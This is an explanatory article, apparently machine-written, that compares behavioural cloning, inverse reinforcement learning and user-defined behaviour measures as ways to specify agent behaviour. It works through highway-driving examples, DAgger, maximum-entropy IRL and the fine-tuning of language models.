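# User-defined measures of behaviour, imitation learning and inverse reinforcement learning as ways to specify what an agent should do

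## Policies, demonstrations and measures of behaviour

Reinforcement learning trains a software agent by trial and error. A rule called the reward function gives each of the agent's steps a number, and training changes the agent to increase the total. A game's score already provides such a rule. For most other tasks somebody has to write one, and the textbooks offer little help. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, found that the standard text by Sutton and Barto spends four paragraphs on how to design a reward when no performance metric exists yet.

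Driving illustrates the difficulty well because so many people can do it. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) listed some of what a highway driver trades off: a safe following distance, distance from pedestrians, a reasonable speed, perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane, and not too many lane changes. A reward function needs a weight for each of these. Abbeel and Ng could both drive competently, but neither believed he could state the weights. They also pointed out that the "true" reward may be easy to name in English (their candidate was personal happiness) but still useless to a learning algorithm, which needs it as a function of the situations the car gets into.

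A reward function written by hand tends to capture one aspect of the task and miss others. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) gives the example of a car merging into a congested freeway. A designer might give +1 for an action that narrows the speed difference between the merging car and the traffic near the junction, and −1 for an action that widens it. This rewards matching speeds but leaves out the gaps in front and behind, so the designer adds terms and tunes them. Added terms can also have unwanted effects. For example, Knox and colleagues note that a seemingly sensible penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

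People who cannot write the reward can usually demonstrate the behaviour they want, for example by driving a car, or watch a drive and judge whether it was good. Sometimes a person can recognise the right behaviour but cannot demonstrate it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) addresses such tasks, including controlling a robot that has many joints and a body very unlike a human's.

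These abilities give the user three ways to specify what an agent should do. The user can record demonstrations and either train the agent to copy them or let an algorithm infer a reward function that would explain them. The third way is to define a measure of behaviour and use it to steer the agent towards some reference. Such a measure consists of a summary of what happened in a run and a rule for how far apart two summaries are.

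### The decision process

All three approaches describe a task as a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states (the situations that can arise), a set of actions, a probability P(s′ | s, a) of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s, a distribution over starting states, a reward function R and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The discount factor makes later rewards count for less. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, so with γ = 0.99 a reward 100 steps ahead keeps about 37% of its weight.

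A policy π is the rule, usually a trained network, that the agent uses to pick actions; π(a | s) is the probability that it picks action a in state s. Running a policy produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on. A demonstration is a trajectory that somebody produced to show the wanted behaviour. Reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected discounted sum of rewards, E[Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ)].

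A feature φ is a measurable aspect of a state or trajectory, such as whether the car is touching another car or which lane it is in. Many methods assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features, R(s) = w · φ(s). The policy's feature expectations are then the average discounted total of each feature when the agent follows it:

μ(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ)]

and the value of the policy is simply w · μ(π). The assumption splits the problem neatly in two. The quantities in μ(π) are things anyone can count from recordings. The weights w are what Abbeel and Ng could not write down.

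The occupancy measure is a finer description. It records how often a policy visits each pair of state and action, again with later visits discounted:

ρ(s, a) = π(a | s) · Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s)

*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) builds on an earlier theorem that each valid occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy, so two agents with the same occupancy measure act the same way. Adding up features over the occupancy measure gives the feature expectations, but different occupancy measures can give the same feature expectations. For example, a driver who changes lanes once and a driver who changes forty times can both spend 60% of the trip in the right lane.

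### A highway driver in six numbers

Abbeel and Ng built a small driving simulator that is a useful running example. The car travels on a three-lane highway at a constant 25 metres per second, faster than all the other traffic. Three of its five actions steer it into one of the lanes, and the other two take it off the road on the left or the right, parallel to the traffic. Since the car cannot brake, leaving the road is sometimes the only way to avoid a crash.

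One of the authors drove the simulator in five styles, two minutes each, which at ten samples a second gives 1,200 samples per style. The "nice" driver avoids collisions above all and prefers the right lane to the middle, the middle to the left, and any lane to the verge. The "nasty" driver hits as many cars as possible. "Right lane nice" keeps to the right lane and swerves off the road to avoid cars there, while "right lane nasty" drives off the road and comes back to hit them. The fifth driver stays in the middle lane and ignores everybody. These are the demonstrator's own figures, as percentages of the samples:

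| Style | Colliding | Off road, left | Left lane | Middle lane | Right lane | Off road, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | 0.0 | 0.0 | 13.3 | 20.3 | 59.8 | 6.6 |
| Nasty | 11.7 | 0.0 | 6.3 | 46.7 | 47.0 | 0.0 |
| Right lane nice | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 70.6 | 29.1 |
| Right lane nasty | 6.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 29.1 | 70.6 |
| Middle lane | 6.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The last five columns add up to 100 because the car is always in exactly one of those five places; the collision column overlaps with them. Six numbers describe a driver only crudely, but they distinguish all five styles. Fewer might not be enough. For example, the collision column alone would not distinguish the driver who swerves back onto the road to hit cars from the one who merely ignores them, because both spend 6.0% of their time in collisions.

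### What the user hands over

Suppose the user wants the nice style.

To have the agent copy a driver's behaviour, the user provides recorded drives in which each sample pairs a situation (the car's own lane and the positions of the other cars) with the steering action the driver chose. Behavioural cloning, the simplest form of copying, treats these pairs as a supervised learning problem and fits a policy that predicts the action from the situation. The user does not need to state a goal, assign weights or know which aspects of the driving matter, but the recordings must include the actions.

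To have an algorithm infer a reward, the user supplies recorded drives and a list of candidate features. Abbeel and Ng used fifteen features, five for the car's position across the road and ten for the distance to the nearest car in its lane. The algorithm looks for feature weights under which the demonstrated driving scores better than the alternatives, and reinforcement learning then trains a policy on the resulting reward. Abbeel and Ng's version aims for a policy whose feature expectations come close to the demonstrator's. Recordings of the states are enough because the features depend only on states, but the agent also needs a simulator or a real road to try out policies. The user can leave the form of the reward very loose. Arora and Doshi count neural networks among the common forms for the unknown reward, and Ho and Ermon begin their analysis by allowing any function of state and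 action.

A behaviour measure requires different inputs. *Learning to Score Behaviors for Guided Policy Optimization* (Pacchiano, Parker-Holder and colleagues, 2019) describes a behaviour embedding, which is a function that summarises a whole trajectory, such as by its final state, full list of actions or total reward, and a cost function that measures how different two summaries are. The user then picks a reference, and training pushes the agent towards it, or away from it if the reference shows something to avoid.

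On the highway, the embedding could be the function that turns a drive into its row of the table, and the cost could be the sum of the absolute differences between two rows. By this cost, the nasty driver is 64 points from the nice one, and the careful driver who keeps to the right lane is 67 points away. The driver who is trying to hit cars is ranked closer to the ideal than the driver who is trying to avoid them, because the careful driver's time on the verge and absence from the other lanes outweigh the nasty driver's collisions. If the user counts collisions double, the nasty driver moves to 76 points and the order is correct. The user still has to choose weights, but they are now part of the cost instead of the reward function, and the user can test them against examples whose proper order is obvious.

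Each drive gives one summary, so a policy run many times in changing traffic gives a range of summaries. Pacchiano and colleagues therefore treat a policy as a probability distribution over summaries and compare two policies by the Wasserstein distance, which is the least total work needed to move one distribution onto the other.

The reference allows the most choice. It can be a demonstrator's recorded drives, an existing policy, or a target that the user writes down, such as no collisions, 60% of the time in the right lane and never off the road. Recorded drives require somebody to drive, but a written target can describe behaviour that nobody has demonstrated. This is useful, but it also removes the evidence a demonstration gives that the behaviour is possible. The example target may be unachievable in this simulator, because the car cannot brake and must sometimes either leave the road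 or crash.

### Names for the same things

The vocabulary in this literature is not settled. Abbeel and Ng call the task of learning from an expert "apprenticeship learning" and give "imitation learning" and "learning from demonstration" as other names for it. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, also treat the three terms as names for one framework, but prefer "imitation learning". They sort methods partly by whether a method addresses how the expert solves a task, as copying does, or why the expert behaves that way, as inverse reinforcement learning does.

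Other authors define their terms more narrowly. Ho and Ermon define an apprenticeship learning algorithm as one that looks for a policy that performs better than the expert under every cost function in a chosen class (a cost is a reward with the sign reversed). Li, Hutter and Krause (2025), in *Feature-Based vs. GAN-Based Learning from Demonstrations*, open with a disclaimer about terminology, then reserve "learning from demonstrations" for methods that derive a reward signal from recorded states. Their definition deliberately excludes behavioural cloning, which many readers would consider the most typical case.

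From here on, imitation learning means training a policy, by any method, to behave like a demonstrator. Behavioural cloning is its simplest form. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) means inferring a reward function that would explain the demonstrations. Apprenticeship learning means using IRL as a step towards a policy that does as well as the demonstrator. "Learning from demonstrations" covers any method that starts from recordings of a demonstrator, whether or not they include the actions. The person driving is a demonstrator. Most papers say "expert", but that word doesn't suit someone who is aiming at other cars.

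### Replacing demonstrations or adding to them

User-defined measures of behaviour, imitation learning and inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) are not fully separate routes. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) divides imitation learning into behavioural cloning and IRL, then formulates a common strategy for the whole field as finding the policy that minimises a chosen measure of difference between the demonstrator's and the learner's feature distributions. The designer decides what to match, and the paper's list of "behavior descriptors" includes the distribution over states and actions, the average of trajectory features, and the full distribution of those features. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) likewise presents imitation learning in its general form as matching occupancy measures. Li and colleagues write that demonstrations change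 the user's job from engineering a reward to defining or learning a similarity metric.

On this view, imitation learning already includes a measure of behaviour. A user who defines an embedding and a cost function, then uses a demonstrator's driving as the reference, is doing imitation learning with a hand-picked comparison. The measure replaces demonstrations only when the reference comes from another source.

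The questions are therefore whether a user-defined measure can replace demonstrations, so that nobody has to show the behaviour, and whether it can complement them by specifying which aspects of a demonstration the agent should match and which it may ignore. The answers depend on four disputed points: what kinds of instruction each method can express; what each requires of the user, including who picks the features; how much data each needs; and whether a match reached in training holds in new situations and under strong optimisation.

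## The case for copying demonstrations directly

Behavioural cloning requires less from the user than either alternative because it needs only recorded drives. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) point out in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* that training can run safely on the recordings alone, without a simulator or a half-trained car on the road.

The recordings also keep behaviour that a hand-chosen set of features can leave out. If the nice driver habitually changed lanes early when traffic bunched up ahead, none of Abbeel and Ng's fifteen features would capture it. A clone can learn the habit, provided its input includes the traffic the driver was reacting to.

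Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, give this argument a theoretical basis. They show that cloning with the usual loss amounts to estimating the demonstrator's whole probability distribution over trajectories. If the network can represent the demonstrator's policy and there are enough recordings, the clone's distribution approaches the demonstrator's. Any bounded summary of behaviour that a user might define, including the six columns of the highway table, will then have nearly the same average for both, so the user doesn't have to know which summary matters.

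### One training step

Cloning looks for the policy that makes the recorded actions most probable:

maximise Σᵢ log π(aᵢ | sᵢ)

where sᵢ is a recorded situation and aᵢ is what the demonstrator did in it. The negative of the logarithm is the loss for that sample. It is zero if the policy gave the recorded action a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability falls towards zero.

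Suppose the nice driver is in the right lane, a slower car is close ahead and the middle lane is free. The driver moves to the middle lane. An untrained network gives that action a probability of 0.30, so the loss is −ln 0.30 = 1.20. The network computes one score per action and turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. For this kind of output, the gradient has a simple form: the score of the recorded action should rise in proportion to 1 minus its probability, and every other score should fall in proportion to its own probability. A step of size 1, applied directly to the scores, gives these probabilities:

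| Action | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Off road, left | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Left lane | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Middle lane (recorded) | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| Right lane | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Off road, right | 0.10 | 0.08 |

The loss falls to 0.63. In practice the step changes the network's weights, which also shifts its behaviour in similar situations.

Suppose the recordings contain ten situations that look the same to the network. The driver took the middle lane in seven, stayed put in two and went onto the verge in one. The policy with the lowest average loss gives these actions probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, matching how often the driver took each one. A policy that always took the middle lane might drive better, but its loss would be infinite.

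Waymo, the self-driving car company, applied this loss to 447,000 hours of driving by its safety drivers (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025, *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*). The models choose each small movement from a fixed vocabulary, much as the highway car chooses among five actions. As computing power grew, both the loss and failures in simulated 30-second drives fell predictably. A failure meant causing a collision or making much more or much less progress than the human driver had. The models also learned from the other road users in the recordings. Ten miles of watching another vehicle helped as much as two or three demonstrated miles.

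The simulated driver, however, combined copying with a small user-defined measure. At each step it sampled 128 plans and picked one by a hand-written rule that favoured plans close to the rest and added a bonus for progress along the route. More data also may not always help as much. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) trained cloned drivers on growing datasets and found that their results approached a plateau after about 20,000 scenes.

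### How small errors compound

A clone learns from situations that the demonstrator got into, but once it drives, its own actions determine what it sees next. Suppose it steers slightly too far left and the car ends up 30 centimetres off its usual line. The demonstrator rarely drove there, so the recordings contain few views from that position and nothing that shows how to get back. The clone's next prediction is therefore less reliable, the car drifts further, and what it sees becomes even less like the recordings.

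A policy that errs in 1% of steps in situations like those in the demonstrations would make one mistake in 100 steps, on average, if no error affected the next step. If every step after its first error were also wrong, it would make about 37. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes the general worst case, in which the number of mistakes grows with the square of the task's length. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that with continuous actions the error can grow exponentially with the task's length, even in a physically stable system.

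Ross and colleagues demonstrated the problem in two video games. In a kart race on a track floating in space, a simple linear controller learned to copy a human's steering from a shrunken image of the screen. Extra laps from the human did not make the controller fall off less often, because the laps were much alike and never showed how to recover from a mistake. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the demonstrator was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The program trained to copy it often ended up pressed against an obstacle, a position the demonstrations did not cover.

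### Asking the demonstrator again

Their remedy, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), collects labels in the situations that the learner itself gets into:

1. Train a clone on the demonstrator's recordings.
2. Let the clone act, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the demonstrator what to do in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, train a new clone, and repeat from step 2.

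In the kart race, each round added one lap, or about 1,000 labelled images. The kart almost never fell off the track after five rounds and never did after fifteen.

That is roughly 15,000 labels for one track, and a person has to supply a steering position for each image while the learner's bad driving determines what appears on the screen. Unlike cloning, DAgger also needs the demonstrator to stay available throughout training and a half-trained policy to be run, which for a car means using a simulator or a real road. *Rectify, Don't Regret* (2026) identifies manual labelling as the limit on how far the method scales. When a program can provide the demonstrations, most of this manual work is unnecessary. *RoG-DAgger* (2026), for example, runs an expert driving model alongside the learner in simulation and trains on the expert's corrections.

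*Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) describes two other ways to get recoveries into the data without repeated questions. NVIDIA added artificially shifted and rotated camera views to PilotNet's training data, and a method called DART disturbs the demonstrator's control so that the recordings include corrections.

Researchers have not settled how often cloning needs such help. Foster and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, interactive methods such as DAgger have no advantage over cloning with the logarithmic loss, as long as the same network is used at every time step and can represent the demonstrator's policy. The kart's linear controller probably could not represent a human driver's policy, which may be why DAgger helped it so much. Foster and colleagues caution that their result may not account for such mismatches.

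### Fine-tuning a language model

Supervised fine-tuning of a language model applies the same method to text instead of driving. The situation is the prompt plus the text the model has written so far, and the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word). Training raises the probability of each token in good responses written by people or other models. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the loss is computed on the response, not the prompt. Similarly, a driving model trained this way learns to predict the steering, not the traffic.

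Copying demonstrations is often the first stage in training a model, before reinforcement learning. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of such training, a search agent needed examples of the tool format before it could produce well-formed output for reinforcement learning to grade. Good examples are expensive, and *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of research agents, describes the common practice of having a stronger model provide them.

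In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with 4 billion parameters to fix real software faults, using a 30-billion-parameter model as the demonstrator. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses tests to check whether a repair works, the small model solved 11.2% of tasks before training and 22.9% after fine-tuning on the larger model's successful runs. The share of runs in which it submitted any repair rose from 52% to 98%, so part of the gain came from learning to finish the job in the expected form. Reinforcement learning from test results reached only 11.6%, although it used a smaller set of training tasks.

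Compounding errors appear here too, because one bad edit early in a run leaves the agent in a codebase unlike any in the examples. Li, Qiang and colleagues therefore adapted DAgger. They chose at random whether the large or small model acted on each turn. The large model acted less often as training went on, but it labelled every turn. The small model's score rose to 27.3%. An 8-billion-parameter version scored 29.8%, up from 23.4% with fine-tuning. With a model as the demonstrator, labelling takes computing time, but nobody has to watch the failed attempts.

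### Every action counts the same

The main objection to cloning is that the user cannot specify what matters. Each recorded action counts once in the training loss, whether it prevented a crash or was a twitch of the wrist.

In a two-minute drive of 1,200 samples, a driver might spend 1,190 holding the lane with slight steering jitter and ten acting to keep a safe distance. One network learns the jitter a little better and raises the probability of each routine action by 5%, which adds 58 to the total log-probability. Another learns the jitter no better but raises the probability of each of the ten safety actions from 0.1 to 0.9, which adds only 22. Cloning therefore scores the first network higher. This problem arises when data or capacity is limited, since a large enough network with enough data could learn both. But the method as it stands gives the user no way to settle the trade-off.

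Experiments confirm that a model can copy demonstrations closely and still drive badly. In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) trained 45 models in a driving simulator and compared their steering errors on recorded drives with their success at reaching a destination. Among the better half of the models, the absolute correlation was only 0.39. Two models had similar errors, yet one completed most of its trips and the other crashed on every one, typically by turning at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction. The average error can be the same for random steering errors, which tend to cancel out, and for a steady bias to one side, which ends in a crash.

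Newer driving systems show a similar pattern. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) cites earlier findings that distance from the demonstrator's path does not reliably predict driving quality. Its own comparison of eight methods found a correlation of 0.90 between driving quality and a composite score that people designed, with components such as progress and collisions. The sample is small, but the result favours measures in which people specify what matters. Baniodeh and colleagues found that copying accuracy and simulated driving improved together, but they compared models that differed only in scale, while the other studies compared different designs.

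Common behaviour in the demonstrations can also keep a clone from learning rare behaviour. Codevilla and colleagues (2019) describe an "inertia problem" in driving. A car waiting at a red light stays still in nearly every recorded frame, so the clone learns that a stationary car should not accelerate. It then stops too often and has trouble starting again. The demonstrator was a program that obeyed every traffic rule, so the fault came from the copying.

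One repair is to give some samples more weight. *Investigating Behavior Cloning from Few Demonstrations for Autonomous Driving* (2026) gave rare actions more weight and produced much better driving than plain cloning, especially in a town absent from the training data. Rarity is only a proxy for importance, though, since an accidental swerve is rare too. *Towards Balanced Behavior Cloning from Imbalanced Datasets* (2025) lets the designer set how accurately the robot should learn each behaviour. This again leaves the user to decide what matters, as with a selective similarity metric, which compares only chosen aspects of a demonstration.

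Cloning also copies the demonstrator's faults. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis warn that a flawed demonstrator's errors can pass into the learner, particularly in unusual situations. *Ask, Clarify, Optimize* (2026) uses this effect deliberately, fine-tuning a language model on human responses so that it manages stock with the limited rationality of a real manager. A user who wants good stock management would get the same limitations without wanting them. DAgger does not help, because the corrections come from the same demonstrator. *What Broke & Why* adds that imitation "cannot reach anything you can only judge", which rules out tasks such as controlling a many-jointed robot that a person can assess but not operate.

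### The risk of choosing badly

Defenders of cloning can reply that a user who must choose what matters may choose wrongly, as happened when all six columns of the highway table had equal weight.

Specialists can also misjudge which measure to use. Codevilla and colleagues (2018) tried to improve on plain steering error by weighting errors at high speed more heavily and by adding up errors over successive moments, so that a steady bias would stand out. Both changes were based on how cars crash. To their surprise, neither predicted driving success better than simple absolute error. A cruder measure, which recorded only whether the model steered left, right or straight, did slightly better.

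In the 2019 study, Codevilla and colleagues made a related argument about systems that explicitly represent causes such as traffic lights. These systems avoid the inertia problem in principle, but at the time they still drove worse than end-to-end clones. Codevilla and colleagues explained that designers leave out some causes, such as unexpected obstacles, and that the system cannot recover from something its perception stage misses. This evidence is old. It also concerns a policy's inputs, which are chosen separately from what a behaviour measure compares, so a measure that omits obstacles can still be used to train a policy that sees them.

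Cloning also leaves the designer to choose the network's inputs. Codevilla and colleagues included the car's speed because the network could not learn when to brake without it. That input made the inertia shortcut possible, and to weaken the shortcut they had to train the network on a second task, predicting speed from the camera image.

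## The case for inferring a reward from demonstrations

A clone of the nice driver has learned how to steer in situations like the recorded ones. If the highway gains a fourth lane, much of that knowledge no longer applies, but the driver's reasons for steering that way (avoiding collisions, keeping right where possible) still do. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover those reasons as a reward function.

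Ng and Russell (2000) were the first to state the problem formally, in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. According to the review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they wanted to model how people and animals learn, and to build agents that succeed at a task. They argued that a reward often describes behaviour much more concisely than a policy does. Abbeel and Ng called the reward "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", and said that all of reinforcement learning rests on this premise. On the highway, a reward with fifteen weights can replace a policy that has to name an action for every arrangement of cars. There is also some support from biology. Abbeel and Ng cite work that explains the arm movements of primates by one principle, that the limb should move with as little jerk as possible.

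Inferring a reward also helps with compounding errors. Reinforcement learning runs the half-trained policy, so a car learning to drive drifts off course during training, receives less reward there and learns to come back.

### Guessing the reward and testing the guess

Abbeel and Ng assume that the demonstrator's true reward has the form R\*(s) = w\* · φ(s), with each feature scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The absolute values of the unknown weights add up to at most 1. The algorithm estimates the demonstrator's feature expectations μ_E from the recordings and then proceeds as follows:

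1. Pick any policy and measure its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights w, of length at most 1, that give the demonstrator the largest lead over the closest of the policies found so far. This lead is the margin, t = max over w of min over j of w · (μ_E − μ_j).
3. If t is no larger than a chosen tolerance ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for the reward w · φ(s).
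5. Measure the new policy's feature expectations, add it to the list and return to step 2.

Step 2 infers a reward by the same calculation that a support vector machine, a standard classifier, uses to find the widest gap between two groups of points. Here the gap separates the demonstrator from all the learner's policies.

A small invented example shows the loop at work. Suppose the only features are collisions and time in the right lane. The demonstrator never collides and spends 60% of the time in the right lane. The learner starts with a random policy that collides 10% of the time and spends 20% in the right lane. Ignoring discounting, the rounds could go like this:

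| Round | Weight on collisions | Weight on right lane | Margin | Best policy for that reward | Its collisions | Its time in right lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.24 | 0.97 | 0.41 | Stay in the right lane, ignore traffic | 6% | 100% |
| 2 | −1.00 | −0.05 | 0.08 | Stay on the verge | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | −1.00 | 0.06 | 0.04 | Keep right, swerve off the road to avoid cars | 0% | 74% |
| 4 | | | 0 | Stop | | |

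The demonstrator differs from the random driver mostly in the choice of lane, so the first reward is almost entirely for driving in the right lane. The best policy under that reward hits the cars there. The second reward corrects this with a heavy penalty for collisions, and the third restores a mild preference for the right lane. By the fourth round, no choice of weights gives the demonstrator a higher score than every policy on the list.

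None of these policies spends 60% of its time in the right lane. In Abbeel and Ng's method, a person can examine the policies and pick one, or the algorithm can mix them by choosing one at random before each drive. In the example, it would use the careful right-lane policy for 81% of drives and the verge policy for the other 19%. The averages then match the demonstrator's exactly, although no single drive resembles the demonstrator's driving.

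Abbeel and Ng prove that the loop always ends. The maximum number of rounds grows slightly faster than linearly with the number of features, and roughly in proportion to 1/ε².

### Why a match is enough

Suppose the final policy π has feature expectations within a distance ε of the demonstrator's. The gap between their values under the true reward is then

|w\* · μ_E − w\* · μ(π)|
≤ ‖w\*‖ · ‖μ_E − μ(π)‖
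≤ 1 · ε = ε

The first line holds because a policy's value is the dot product of the weights and its feature expectations. The second applies the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which a dot product is at most the product of the two vectors' lengths. The third holds because the weights have length at most 1 and the policies' feature expectations are at most ε apart.

The derivation holds whether the driver cares only about collisions, only about the right lane, or about any mix of the two, so a user who cannot write down the weights does not need to. If the true reward also depends on something outside the chosen features, the loss grows at most in proportion to the largest amount of reward that the features miss.

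The bound also limits how much a matching policy can outperform the demonstrator. Paul Christiano makes this point in Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* and adds that the method reproduces every quirk of the demonstration that a weighted sum of features can detect. Later versions can avoid this limit. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) cites a game-theoretic one by Syed and Schapire that may find a policy better than the human's.

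### Five learned drivers

For each of the five driving styles, Abbeel and Ng gave the algorithm one two-minute drive and fifteen features and ran it for 30 rounds. These are the learned policies' figures as percentages of time, with the demonstrator's in brackets:

| Style | Colliding | Left lane | Middle lane | Right lane | Off road, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | 0.0 (0.0) | 9.0 (13.3) | 22.9 (20.3) | 60.4 (59.8) | 7.6 (6.6) |
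| Nasty | 13.3 (11.7) | 10.5 (6.3) | 32.0 (46.7) | 57.6 (47.0) | 0.0 (0.0) |
| Right lane nice | 0.0 (0.0) | 0.0 (0.0) | 0.0 (0.3) | 74.5 (70.6) | 25.5 (29.1) |
| Right lane nasty | 5.7 (6.0) | 0.0 (0.0) | 0.0 (0.3) | 26.7 (29.1) | 73.3 (70.6) |
| Middle lane | 5.4 (6.0) | 0.0 (0.0) | 100.0 (100.0) | 0.0 (0.0) | 0.0 (0.0) |

The learned nice driver is very close to its demonstrator. The absolute differences between them add up to about 8 points, compared with 64 between the nice and nasty demonstrators. The learned nasty driver matches its demonstrator less closely, with a total difference of 31 points. The nasty demonstrator was trying to hit cars, and the learned version hit more of them. It also spent more time in the right lane and less in the middle.

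The inferred weights mostly look sensible. The weight on collisions is −0.077 for the nice driving style and +0.234 for the nasty one. For the nice style, the weight on the right lane is 0.032, compared with about 0.008 for each of the other lanes. Abbeel and Ng stress that their theory guarantees nothing about these values.

Nobody had written down the true reward, so the learned drivers could not be scored on it. Instead, the paper reports a judgement that each one "qualitatively" reproduced its style. The loop used the features to produce several policies, and a person picked the final one for each style by inspecting the whole drive, so the table describes drivers that somebody had already judged acceptable.

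### The measure inside the method

Abbeel and Ng's guarantee requires the algorithm to match the features but not to find the true reward, so their method already contains a behaviour measure. The embedding turns a drive into its discounted feature totals, the cost is the straight-line distance between average totals, and the reference is the demonstrator's driving. The user defines the embedding by choosing the features. Each inferred reward pushes the learner towards the reference, and Christiano prefers to call it a classifier that distinguishes the human from the agent.

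This measure is cruder than the one Pacchiano and colleagues use because it compares only averages, so it counts the coin-tossing driver as a perfect match. If the demonstrator spends 60% of every drive in the right lane, the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of drives is about 23 percentage points, since the coin-tosser spends 74% of most drives in that lane and never uses it in the rest.

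A reward that works as a classifier can also mislead an agent that cannot copy everything the human does. Christiano imagines a video game in which the human sometimes collects a star, which the agent cannot learn to do. Collecting stars then becomes the best way to tell the human from the agent, and an agent trained to collect them may end up with very few points, even if it could have scored as well as the human. Abbeel and Ng avoid the problem by assuming that reinforcement learning finds the best policy for any reward in the class. When the agent cannot match every feature, the choice of weights matters again. Christiano suggests that the human inspect what the classifier has learned and stop collecting stars.

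### Maximum entropy

Many policies, and many mixtures of policies, can produce the same feature averages, and Abbeel and Ng's theory gives no reason to prefer one over another. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the probability distribution over whole trajectories that matches the demonstrator's average feature totals and is otherwise as spread out as possible. Entropy measures the spread. In an environment without randomness, the distribution has a simple form:

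P(trajectory) ∝ exp(θ · f)

where f is the trajectory's feature totals and θ is the reward weights. Trajectories with equal rewards are equally likely, and one whose reward is higher by 1 is about 2.7 times as likely. A demonstrator's occasional bad choice is therefore improbable but not impossible, which lets the method learn from people who make mistakes.

Training adjusts the weights to make the demonstrated trajectories more probable. The gradient for each feature's weight is the demonstrator's average total for that feature minus the learner's. If the demonstrator spends 60% of the time in the right lane and the learner spends 45%, the weight on the right lane goes up. Training converges when the totals match, so the ε bound applies too.

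Ziebart and colleagues tested the method with more than 100,000 miles of GPS data they collected from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They described each route by 22 features, such as miles on each type of road and the number of hard left turns. They trained on a fifth of the usable trips and predicted the routes of the other 7,403 from their start and end points. On average, the predicted route covered 78.8% of the distance the driver had taken. The figure was 72.4% for predicting the fastest route and 75.3% for an earlier method that looks for feature weights under which the demonstrated routes score better than the alternatives by a clear margin. The improvement is modest, but the model can also estimate how likely a driver is to take a particular street.

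### Inferring rewards for language models

Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, describe text generation as a decision process in which only the reward is missing. The transitions are known exactly, because choosing a token just adds it to the text, so practice is limited only by computing power. Developers have to use data to learn a reward for qualities such as helpfulness.

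The adversarial approach trains a second model, a discriminator, to distinguish demonstrated responses from the first model's. The discriminator estimates the probability D that a response is a demonstration, and the reward is log D − log(1 − D). This does the job of step 2 of Abbeel and Ng's loop, but with a neural network instead of the weighted sum. The user no longer has to choose features, but the network may learn poor ones. Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *InverseRLignment*, used demonstrations written by GPT-4 to train much smaller models. They warn that a discriminator can tell the two models' responses apart by verb choice or formatting, and that a model trained on the resulting reward would learn the style without becoming more helpful.

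Their remedy is to keep GPT-4's text out of the comparison. They first fine-tune the small model on the demonstrations, then train the discriminator to distinguish the model's responses before fine-tuning from those after. Both sets come from the same model, so the differences are more likely to reflect what it learned from the demonstrations. They use the resulting reward to pick the best of several responses from the fine-tuned model. When GPT-4 judged helpfulness, it preferred these picks 93% of the time and the fine-tuned model's ordinary responses 3% of the time. For harmlessness, the figures were 68% and 18%. GPT-4 was judging imitations of itself, which may have inflated the results, although separate reward models also favoured the method.

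Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, met the same problem with demonstrations of step-by-step reasoning. They count the model's own reasoning as good when it reaches the same final answer as the demonstration, and they add demonstrations with deliberate errors to the bad examples, so the discriminator cannot succeed by recognising who wrote the reasoning. On grade-school mathematics problems, one 7-billion-parameter model answered 85.8% correctly after training on the inferred reward, against 70.1% after fine-tuning. The method beat fine-tuning in seven of nine combinations of model and test, counting the best of three versions of the reward in each. With a version that scored every token, the same 7-billion-parameter model answered only 38.4% correctly. People also chose to label reasoning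 by whether its final answer matches the demonstration's, so the training labels still depend on a user-defined measure.

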